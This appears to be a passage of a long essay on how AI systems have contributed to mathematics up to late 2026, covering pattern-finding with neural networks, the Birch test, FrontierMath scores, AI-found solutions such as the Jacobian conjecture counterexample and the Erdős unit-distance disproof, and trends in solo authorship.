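The best evidence for a larger role comes from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the weighted sum of the a_p that varies most from curve to curve. The method gets no information about ranks, yet when He and colleagues applied it to curves of similar conductor, they found that the weights rise and fall in a wave. The method had in a sense produced the murmuration, but a person had to narrow the range of conductors, plot the weights and see that the wave was worth investigating.

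He and colleagues also suggest that if Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had never made their conjecture, an experiment like this would probably have led to it. They argue that anyone starting from the number of solutions would naturally subtract the expected value, which gives the a_p. They say the weights of a trained program would then come close to the sum in the conjecture. This is plausible, but hard to judge in hindsight. He had failed to find anything in number theory until two specialists told him what data to use, and they knew that the a_p mattered partly because of this conjecture.

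Language models can now take over some of the search for patterns. Alfarano, Bianucci and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning the Arithmetic of Boyd's Mahler Measure Conjectures*, studied a conjecture that links a family of polynomials, one for each whole number k, to elliptic curves through an unknown fraction r_k. They wanted to know how r_k depends on k. Computing the first 250,000 cases took about three years of processor time. Claude then helped analyse the data and suggested patterns. In all but six cases, 1/r_k was a whole number, and its size could be estimated from the curve's conductor.

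The team also trained neural networks on the same data. The networks never learned to predict r_k exactly, but one that was asked to predict how often 2 divides 1/r_k produced results suggesting regularities that the team's formula doesn't fully capture. This resembles He's position in 2017, when a network had evidently learned something that nobody could state. The researchers write that people directed the whole project and interpreted the results.

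### A theorem about knots

In 2021, DeepMind, Google's AI company, showed how to get from a network's success to a precise statement. Alex Davies and colleagues there worked with university mathematicians on knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that can be calculated from a drawing of the knot. Others are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, measured in a suitable curved geometry.

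The mathematicians suspected that the signature was related to the geometry. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It succeeded far more often than chance would allow, so some relation had to exist.
2. They measured how strongly the prediction reacted to small changes in each input. Only three of the inputs mattered much.
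3. They combined these three into a new invariant, the natural slope, and conjectured that it is close to twice the signature.
4. Their first estimate of how close held up in several large datasets, but they then built special knots that violated it. They corrected the estimate and proved the new version.

Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, call this the pivotal study for deep learning in mathematical research. They also say that the method works only for questions with plenty of representative data, and that it needs people who understand both machine learning and the mathematics in depth. They consider the automation limited, since people usually also supply the proof.

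The review lists further successes. In one of the earliest, string theorists trained a logistic regression, examined which inputs it relied on, and arrived at a new conjecture that mathematicians later proved. The same approach also led to a new lower bound in arithmetic geometry. The knot theorem was therefore not an isolated success, but in each case people had to turn a prediction into a mathematical statement.

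### The Birch test

Yang-Hui He helped to devise a standard for such discoveries. In the autumn of 2023 he and other mathematicians and physicists were at a research programme in Cambridge, where they watched a recorded lecture by Birch. ChatGPT had by common consent passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, so they half-jokingly proposed a harder test and named it after Birch. He and Mikhail Burtsev described it in Nature in January 2024. An AI discovery passes the test if it is

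- automatic, meaning that the AI produces it without people intervening in the process;
- interpretable, meaning that it is precise enough to state as a conjecture;
- non-trivial, meaning that it is hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on.

Above all, He adds, it must make Birch happy. He judges the cases in this section as follows:

| Discovery | He's verdict |
|---|---|
| Hodge numbers, 2017 | Fails, because it isn't interpretable |
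| Knots, 2021 | Fails, because the authors could prove it themselves, so it wasn't hard enough |
| Murmurations, 2022 | Non-trivial, but fails because it wasn't automatic |

He is admirably strict about his own work, but he doesn't apply the test consistently. He says murmurations fail because people intervened, yet people intervened at least as much in the work on knots, where they chose the quantities, built the new invariant and corrected the conjecture. He fails the knot result because its discoverers proved it quickly, which is also odd, since a theorem proved quickly can still be important. And if a conjecture must stay open for a while to count as non-trivial, the test will get harder to pass as AI gets better at proving things, even if the conjectures are just as good.

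This matters for He's most interesting suggestion, that the AI results of summer 2026, such as the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, may meet the standard. He calls them automatic, as interpretable as a theorem can be, and "hardly trivial", though he says he has yet to ask Birch whether they make him happy. But like the knot theorem, these results came with their proofs or counterexamples. If that made the knot theorem trivial, it should count against them too. They pass if difficulty and interest are enough, but then He should reconsider his verdict on the knot theorem.

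Even if the summer's results pass, they would not contradict his remark that no major conjecture by an AI has passed, because they answered questions that people had already asked. By contrast, no one seems to have asked before 2022 why the average a_p rises and falls in waves, although the data had been available since the 1950s.

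## Whether AI can solve important open problems

Yang-Hui He told Bischoff that it was "only a matter of time" before AI solved important open problems. He was right, but his evidence was too weak to show it. It came from FrontierMath, whose problems already had answers, and an AI that can solve such problems may still fail on one that no one has solved. Much better evidence came in the second half of 2026.

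### FrontierMath

If an AI has to write proofs in a test of advanced mathematics, experts must spend time reading them all. FrontierMath problems require only a single exact number as the answer. A very easy example would be to add up all the primes below one million. Nobody will guess the answer, 37,550,402,023, and a program can compare it with the stored solution at once. He writes that answers to the hardest problems must have at least about 20 digits. One published problem, by the number theorist Ken Ono, has several layers of definitions and a whole-number answer of about 70 digits. However, nobody checks the reasoning, so a model gets full marks for a correct number even if it couldn't justify it.

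Epoch AI launched the benchmark in December 2024, when the best models solved 2% of it. Mathematicians thought it would stay difficult for AI for years, but by April 2025 an OpenAI model was solving about a fifth of the problems, according to the Financial Times. Epoch therefore added a fourth tier of 50 problems, each of which would take top mathematicians working together weeks or months to solve. Thirty experts, including He, met in Berkeley that May to write some of them.

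They worked in secrecy because a problem that appears online can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce the answer instead of working it out. Contributors had sent earlier problems to Epoch over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In Berkeley, the organisers had lunch and dinner brought in, and He recalled needing a security card to go to the toilet.

OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and makes some of the models tested on it. It also has exclusive access to some of the problems, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). A high score by an OpenAI model would be suspect if no other company's models came close. But Anthropic's models now score almost as high without that access, so the access can't explain the general rise in scores.

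The interview needs correcting on two points. A reader could easily take the Berkeley problems for open ones, but Epoch paid its authors to submit each problem together with the solution and a proof. He also told Bischoff that AI solved 10 percent of them within a month. In his later essay, which relies on Epoch's chart, that score came about five months after the meeting:

| Date | Best score on Tier 4, according to He |
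|---|---|
| April 2025 | Practically zero |
| October 2025 | About 10% |
| Summer 2026 | 90% (Anthropic's Claude Fable) |
| Autumn 2026 | Slightly above 90% (OpenAI's latest models) |

On the 48 of the 50 problems that Epoch keeps private, the models went from about five correct answers to about 43 in less than a year. They also did better than Epoch had estimated for the benchmark as a whole. An October 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* estimated that the models available then could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. Those models had solved 57% of it at least once.

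Yang-Hui He goes too far in concluding that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. Tier 4 contains only problems that their writers could solve and that have a number as the answer. A researcher often doesn't know whether a problem has a solution they can find, and usually has to supply a proof.

### Problems that nobody had solved

In January 2026, Epoch AI started a separate collection of unsolved problems. AI had already solved several of the roughly 700 Erdős problems on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that it was hard to tell how significant these problems were or how much effort people had put into them. The label "solved" can also mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Bloom's list changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had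 solved some of them years earlier.

Epoch chose problems for which a computer program, called a verifier, can recognise a solution that nobody has seen yet. Hadamard matrices are a good example. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. This one has four rows:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
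| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Until 2026, 668 was the smallest size for which nobody knew whether such a table exists. There are too many tables of that size to try them all, but a program can check a proposed one in moments by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. In August, a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

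Epoch also runs the leading models on the whole collection. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a model gets four attempts at each problem and can write up to a million tokens, or pieces of words, per attempt. A solution counts on the main chart only after a mathematician confirms it.

In early August, AI had solved three of the 50 problems, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By the autumn the count stood at ten of 49. The mathematicians who proposed and refereed the problems had graded them in advance:

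| Grade | Solved | Posed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |

This is a success rate of 20%, compared with 90% on Tier 4. Ten solutions in a few months are still impressive, since professional mathematicians had failed to solve these problems. The numbers in the upper grades are too small to show whether AI does better or worse on important problems.

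AI solved five of the ten alone, and people solved the other five with its help. Epoch originally counted a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked autonomously, but found that this hid too much. One of the problems was to find a polynomial whose roots have exactly the symmetries of M23, an exceptional finite group. A team found one in August, and one member said it would be practically impossible to sharply separate the human and AI contributions. Epoch first called this a human solution. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and it suggests counting them as AI solutions when there are only two categories.

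The collection keeps changing. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that AI had settled a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 but failed to prove. Epoch later dropped this problem because it wasn't notable enough. It also dropped another because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough for the verifier exists. Removing the solved problem slightly lowers AI's score, and removing the other slightly raises it.

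OpenAI is again in a special position because it is the only customer that has bought access to the verifiers. This time, though, Epoch owns the benchmark and developed it independently. A company with a verifier can test any number of attempts in private and announce only a success. The solution would still be correct, but outsiders wouldn't know how often the company had failed.

### The Jacobian conjecture

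The first of the summer's most famous results was also easy to check. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into a new list by means of polynomials. An example is

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

Someone who knows the result (u, v) can recover the original numbers, since y = v and x = u − v². The map x → x² can't be undone, because it sends both 1 and −1 to 1.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. It is 1 everywhere for the map above. For x² it is 2x, which is zero at x = 0, where the map folds the number line onto itself. A polynomial map never folds like this if its determinant is the same non-zero number at every point. In 1939 the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether every such map has an inverse that also consists of polynomials, and the Jacobian conjecture is that it does.

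For other functions the answer is no. The map

(x, y) → (eˣ, y e⁻ˣ)

has the determinant eˣ × e⁻ˣ = 1 everywhere. But the exponential function repeats itself in the complex numbers, so the map sends both (0, 0) and (2πi, 0) to (1, 0). Keller's question was whether polynomials can ever do the same.

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Yang-Hui He credits Claude Fable with finding it. Under the conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the counterexample is a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but which sends three different points to the same place. An inverse would have to send that place to all three points, so none exists and the conjecture is false.

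Checking the result requires differentiating the polynomials, expanding the determinant, which simplifies to −2, and substituting the three points. Lean had confirmed the result by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, since one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture is easy to prove in one dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open, and He writes that he has spent a month discussing it with chatbots.

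The mathematician Stephen Smale had put the conjecture on his list of problems for the twenty-first century, so it was an important open problem. But finding a counterexample may suit a machine particularly well, because it can test many candidates. Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet write a delicate proof of 150 pages, because language models tend to cover gaps with plausible filler. That soon changed, as a Claude model wrote a proof of about 120 pages on the six-sphere in August, and OpenAI's October release included one of 199 pages that Lean has checked.

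### Ten results in August and Navier-Stokes in September

Other conjectures were settled in the same weeks. The Algorithmic Bridge lists a 30-year-old conjecture by Dinitz, Garg and Goemans, which was announced to be false on 23 July, and a 153-year-old one by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, which followed a week later. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results by an early version of its model Astra. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI said nobody had made progress on the main result in any of these problems for at least a decade.

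Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* lists several such results. One is the first example of a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of symmetries that one can combine, and it is sofic if shuffles of finitely many objects can imitate it as closely as one likes. For about thirty years, nobody could prove that any group was not sofic. Another result lowers the general upper limit, unchanged since 1978, on how much of a high-dimensional space equal balls can fill. A search for examples could not have produced this second result, because it is neither a counterexample nor a construction.

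The cost is uncertain because OpenAI phrased it ambiguously. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's announcement, which puts the cost of the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000. That sounds like a total for all ten, but Willison and Collas took it as the cost of each. Either way, the solutions cost less than a month of a mathematician's time.

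Willison also noticed that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems the model failed to solve. Understanding AI guessed that the model had succeeded on at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried, and noted that its failures included the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

Five weeks later, OpenAI announced a solution to one case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which is on that list. For a fluid such as water, the equations are

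∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p and ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point and time. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side gives the causes of that acceleration, internal friction (ν∆u) and differences in pressure (−∇p). The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Engineers compute approximate solutions to these equations every day, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere within a finite time.

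On the morning of his talk at Tsinghua, Yang-Hui He learned that the problem had been solved. He had predicted since January that someone would solve it by the end of the year, though he had expected it to be DeepMind. He credits internal models at both Anthropic and OpenAI. By the time he wrote up his talk, there was a formalized proof in Lean, which settles whether the argument is correct. He expects a committee to take more than a year to confirm the solution, and thinks it is appropriate to take that long.

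OpenAI spent about $15 million on computing for this result, according to Buckmaster and Alpöge, who are in a dispute with the company over credit (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). OpenAI denies having used their ideas. If it did use them, human mathematicians would deserve much more of the credit, but this would not affect the proof's validity.

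### The October release in numbers

The 6 October release is better evidence than the August results because OpenAI also said how many problems the model had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The table gives their percentages and the counts these imply.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | About 4,000 | |
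| Problems with published results | 372 | 9% of those it tried |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | About 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved only in special cases | About 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| With a complete proof in Lean | About 156 | 42% of the 372 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 | 21% of the 372 |

The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. This is close to the guess about the August results and far below the scores on FrontierMath. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the choice of problems. For research, 6% is still extraordinary, because hardly any mathematician solves even one famous problem in a lifetime.

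The model also did most of this with little guidance. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000, based on the average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro that OpenAI reports. If each failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on all 4,000 problems, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem with a result.

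It is less clear how many of the proofs are correct. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors within a day of the release. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics. The low numbers of withdrawals and repairs mostly reflect how little anyone had checked, since few people could have read a long proof closely in four days.

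The Lean proofs are much more reliable if the formal statements match the original problems, but nobody had yet confirmed that match for the release as a whole. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), a selection of the results from computer science and related fields.

机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) gives a different count from Leech and colleagues. It found Lean proofs for about 60% of the problems but only about 50 disproofs. The 60% probably includes problems whose results OpenAI had only partly formalized. The 50 came from a rough search of the abstracts for words such as "counterexample", which would miss some disproofs.

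Some of the results are easy to state:

| Question | What was known | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| How many colours does a plane need if points at distance 1 must differ in colour? | At least 5, at most 7 | At least 6 |
| How fast does the work of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers grow? | No faster than about n^2.37 | No faster than about n^2.25 |
| Can one always cut a shape in n dimensions into n + 1 pieces of smaller diameter? | Not in 64 dimensions | Not even in 9 |

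In the same release, OpenAI says its model proved the full Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture for almost all twists of every elliptic curve, but this proof isn't in Lean. A twist is a related curve made by multiplying the y² in the original curve's equation by a whole number. The model's 62-page paper on another problem is about whether a method exists to decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. David Hilbert asked for such a method for whole numbers in 1900, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that none exists. The paper on fractions relies on two others from the release, so an error in either would undermine it.

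These problems are important to mathematicians, which is what He meant by "important". Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he expects some to follow if people come to understand the new ideas, as has often happened in mathematics.

Leech and colleagues also count apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Language models, including OpenAI's, compared the problems in pairs to rank their importance, and ProofAtlas states that the ranking isn't a consensus of experts. The human reactions are better evidence of importance, and the strongest were to a theorem about the zeta function.

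### A zero-free strip for the zeta function

For numbers s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

For example, ζ(2) is about 1.645. Riemann extended the function to the complex numbers, which correspond to points on a plane. The real part of s is its horizontal position. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every point where the function equals zero has a real part between 0 and 1, so these zeros lie in a vertical strip. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle of the strip, where the real part is 1/2.

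The zeros matter because they determine how irregularly the primes are spread. Let ψ(x) be a weighted count of the primes up to x and their powers, in which every power of a prime p counts as ln p. Then

ψ(x) = x − Σ x^ρ / ρ − (small terms)

The sum runs over all zeros ρ in the strip. A zero with real part β adds a wave of height x^β / |ρ| to the count, so the zeros furthest to the right cause the largest errors. A single zero with real part 0.99 would eventually make the count differ from x by roughly x^0.99, which grows almost as fast as x itself.

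Before October, nobody could rule out such a zero. Mathematicians had proved that there are none in a thin region along the right edge of the strip, but the width of this region shrinks towards 0 higher up. So for any number below 1, however close, there could still have been a zero to the right of it, very far up.

OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros in the strip are symmetric about its middle line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either. This leaves a quarter of the strip without zeros. The table shows what this means for the error in Gauss's estimate, leaving out logarithmic factors.

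| Primes up to | Error at most, from the October theorem | Error at most, from the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | 10¹² |
| 10⁸⁰ | 10⁷⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |

The actual error at 10²⁴ is about 1.7 × 10¹⁰, so the theorem's bound was still far too large. But it was the first theorem to bound the error by a fixed power of x smaller than x. It also holds for all Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study particular classes of primes, such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, just as the zeta function is used to study all primes. It therefore rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of these functions very close to 1 whose possible existence had complicated theorems about primes for decades.

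In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers, said a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for it, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

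The evidence that the proof is correct is unusually good. OpenAI published a Lean version, and someone outside the company has repeated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the intended theorem. Leech and colleagues are less impressed by the proof's originality. The 199-page paper develops a new sieve, a technique for counting primes by removing multiples, but its main contribution is to make two existing methods work together. The model also needed something beyond the standard procedure, and probably far more than three hours of computing.

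The proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded the theorem six weeks later, at least for the zeta function. The hypothesis doesn't cover the Dirichlet L-functions.

### Counting famous problems

Individual successes don't show how much faster mathematicians now get answers, because companies announce the problems that their models solve. A fairer test uses a list of problems drawn up beforehand. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) considers several such lists, including Hilbert's, Smale's and a hundred problems by the Oxford mathematician Ben Green. It concludes that discovery in mathematics has probably accelerated but is hard to measure. Hilbert's list has only 23 problems and Smale's 18, so even a large change in the rate could go unnoticed for years.

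djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in early December, used a longer list. The analysis ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and then counts how many of the top hundred have a solution. By this count, 32 of them fell within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. In that earlier period mathematicians solved fewer than one a year on average, and never more than four in a year.

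The analysis also tests the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. The AI share is consistent with the 21% in the October release. Yang-Hui He also sees no pattern in the kinds of problem AI solves. He attributes the large number of results in combinatorics and number theory to who has been using the models and which problem lists were available.

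Counting mentions avoids the need to judge importance, but it favours famous problems. Problems in large fields get more mentions than equally deep ones in small fields, and a vague research programme may not count as a problem. Companies also aim their models at famous problems. So the 32% can't be taken as AI's success rate on open problems in general, which was 20% on Epoch's collection and 9% in October even with partial results included.

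The count also includes recent problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance, according to djbinder, who writes that AI solved others alone. And if the count includes proofs that neither Lean nor an expert has checked, some of them may turn out to be wrong. But even if half of the 32 solutions failed, the other 16, all within six months, would be four times the previous record for a whole year.

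## Whether AI connects fields, people and forgotten papers

Yang-Hui He also expects two benefits from AI that a count of solved problems would miss. The first is a common language for mathematicians. He told Bischoff that an analytic number theorist and an expert in partial differential equations often can't understand each other, but find common ground once they talk about data, patterns and learning. In this sense, he said, AI "makes mathematics more human". The second benefit is a library in which no mathematical work is lost.

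The two claims are different, though both are about connections. A language model can link two fields without getting anyone in them to talk to each other, and it can draw on a forgotten paper without naming it. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, which linked plane geometry to a distant part of number theory, is a good example of the difference.

### Erdős's question about distances

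In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs. Two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five, the most possible for four points. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof of his conjecture about the problem, and Noga Alon believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the AI's proof that the conjecture is false, along with a personal reflection by each of the nine authors.

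For large n, a square grid is a good start. In a 100 × 100 grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edges has four neighbours at distance 1. Erdős's better idea was to shrink the grid so that a longer distance becomes 1. A grid point has 12 others at distance 5, because one can move 5 steps along a line, or 3 steps one way and 4 the other. Other distances do better still:

| Distance that shrinks to 1 | Neighbours of a point away from the edges | Pairs among 10,000 points |
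|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19,800 |
| 5 | 12 | 56,248 |
| √65 | 16 | 72,144 |
| √325 | 24 | 94,280 |
| √1,105 | 32 | 98,176 |

Larger grids have distances with even more neighbours, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős proved that it can reach about

n^(1 + c / ln ln n)

for some constant c. The exponent sinks towards 1 as n grows, though extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. For any fixed exponent above 1, even 1.001, the number of pairs would eventually stay below n to that power. The best upper limit that anyone has proved, which dates from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

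### How number theory entered

Some number theory was involved from the start. The distance √325 works well because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways: 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15². A number has many such forms if it has many prime factors that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17.

The explanation uses complex numbers. The grid point (a, b) stands for a + bi, and among these numbers 5 is not prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1 and is therefore a step between two points at distance 1. The prime 13 gives (5 + 12i)/13 in the same way, and products of such numbers give more steps. But each further prime is larger than the last and requires a finer grid, which takes more points, so the gain shrinks.

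OpenAI's model kept to a fixed set of primes and changed the number system instead. "Number fields deserve a closer look," its written reasoning says at one point. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions, some extra numbers such as i or √5, and everything that arithmetic can make from them. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Take a prime such as 101 and a number field in which it splits into f pairs of factors. Each pair offers a choice, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with f, while the denominators stay bounded.
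2. Not every combination corresponds to an actual number in the field. But the combinations fall into a limited number of classes, so at least one class contains many of them. Comparing its members with one another yields many actual numbers of length 1.
3. If one draws the whole numbers of such a field directly in the plane, they crowd together without limit. So treat them as points of a regular lattice in 2f dimensions, keep those in a bounded block, and project the block onto the plane. In suitable fields, a step of length 1 in the plane is short in every other direction as well, so enough of these steps stay inside the block.
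4. Repeat this with larger and larger fields. The block then contains about Aᶠ points, and each has about Bᶠ partners at distance 1, where A and B stay fixed.

Multiplying the two gives the number of pairs, which is n^(1 + δ) with δ = ln B / ln A. If A were 1,000 and B were 2, δ would be about 0.1. Any B above 1 refutes Erdős's conjecture, because δ does not shrink as n grows.

The difficulty is keeping B above 1. As the fields grow, the number of classes increases and the lattice gets sparser. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich built infinite towers of fields in which these losses stay limited. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna later showed, with other uses in mind, that primes can keep splitting all the way up such a tower.

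The ingredients therefore existed, and Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed only a few hints, such as to look for a counterexample and to try fields of growing size. But those hints were hard to find. Will Sawin explains that moving Erdős's construction to any other single field gives the same bound, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from fields of limited size. He had thought of letting them grow but found that "a very scary dynamic". Few people met all four conditions that Thomas Bloom says were needed: spending a lot of time on the problem, trying to disprove what Erdős believed, having faith in other number fields and knowing the theory of towers.

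This was a new kind of achievement for AI. Earlier that month, Ju and Dong had written that systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which search for programs that score well, find particular objects but do not connect distant areas of mathematics. Language models were starting to make such connections. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that a proof of another Erdős problem, which an amateur obtained using ChatGPT in April, implicitly linked whole numbers to probability.

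*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that reached the same central idea after 15 rounds of exploration, without internet access. This suggests that the link was not a fluke of one company's model, though the developers chose the problem after OpenAI's success and so knew it was worth the effort.

### What people did with the proof

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney at OpenAI checked the proof, and the company then sent it to outside mathematicians, who found it correct but needlessly complicated. The model had used many primes at once, but Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough if one uses high powers of its factors. Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower.

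The simplified proof also gives a definite value for δ, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is so small that n^δ, the factor gained over n, reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Later that month, Sawin (2026) obtained a far larger δ in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* by tightening every step. For example, he let the primes split a little less completely, which makes the towers much easier to build.

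| | Exponent of n |
|---|---|
| Erdős's grid | Sinks towards 1 |
| OpenAI's model | Above 1, by an unspecified amount |
| Alon and colleagues | 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Sawin | 1.014 |
| Upper limit from 1984 | 1.333 |

With Sawin's exponent, n^δ reaches 2 when n has 22 digits. Sawin's paper is about as long as OpenAI's original, and he says it is far from optimal.

It is less clear whether the link between the fields will lead to further results. Bloom thinks geometers have learned from the proof that number theory is much more useful to them than they suspected, but that it did not give them the powerful new geometric tool that a proof of the conjecture probably would have. Sawin tried the method on two related questions, one about points in three dimensions and one about the smallest number of different distances n points can have, and ran into serious obstacles with both.

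### Whether the people in the two fields met

An AI result gave the nine authors a reason to write a paper together. Alon, Bloom and Gowers work in or near combinatorics, and most of the others are number theorists. Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar had never heard of the problem, while Gowers says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to judge the proof in detail.

Wood makes the best case for Yang-Hui He's claim. She believes that the same group would have found the counterexample if someone had brought its members together a month earlier and everyone had put in the same amount of time. But nobody had any reason to do that. Daniel Litt concludes from this that specialisation has kept mathematicians from doing some good work.

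The order of events weakens the case, however. The geometers and number theorists met after the discovery, because a company needed people to check and explain its proof. OpenAI asked Litt because he knew the towers. If Lean takes over the checking, companies will have less need to invite such people. A geometer stuck on a problem like this one can also now ask a model instead of having to find a number theorist.

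Yang-Hui He's own evidence comes from an earlier kind of AI. For eight years he went from field to field "like a traveling salesman", asking people whether they had data, and he came to work with number theorists, combinatorists and several kinds of geometer. The murmurations team formed this way. Such projects need partners because few people know both machine learning and the subject well enough, but a language model supplies much of both kinds of knowledge. It is also hard to tell how much these collaborations owed to the shared vocabulary of data and how much to his own persistence and sociability.

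Author lists on papers are easier to study than conversations, which leave few records. Contaldi (2026) analysed monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their papers. The table compares submissions from two Septembers and excludes papers also listed under computer science.

| Mathematics papers | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,945 | 8,203 |
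| By one author | 1,142 (29%) | 3,049 (37%) |
| By several authors | 2,803 | 5,154 |
| Different authors | 8,267 | 13,536 |
| Average number of authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 |

The share of papers by a single author had been flat since at least 2022 but began to rise around September 2025, shortly before companies released a group of models that can work on their own for long stretches. Contaldi found a similar rise in two other fields but not in experimental particle physics, where a computer can't replace the people who run the detector. He can't tell which papers used AI, so his evidence for a link is the timing and this difference between fields. He wrote his own paper alone with Claude and had a full draft in under four hours, where he would normally have needed at least a week.

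Joint papers rose by 84%, and there were slightly more of them for each author who posted anything that month (0.38 compared with 0.34). AI seems to have added many solo papers without displacing joint ones, so the table may not contradict Yang-Hui He, although it appears to.

Other studies find the same trend in science as a whole. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, reports that the share of solo papers on arXiv rose from 11.1% to 17.0% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The share had fallen for a decade until 2024. He doesn't try to explain the reversal.

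Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, examined over 300 million works in 26 fields and dates the end of the long decline in solo authorship to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Mathematics was among the fields with a clear change. This fits Contaldi's figures if solo authorship in mathematics first stopped falling and began to rise only later. The change also appears among researchers who had previously published only with others, which suggests that AI now does some of what their co-authors used to do.

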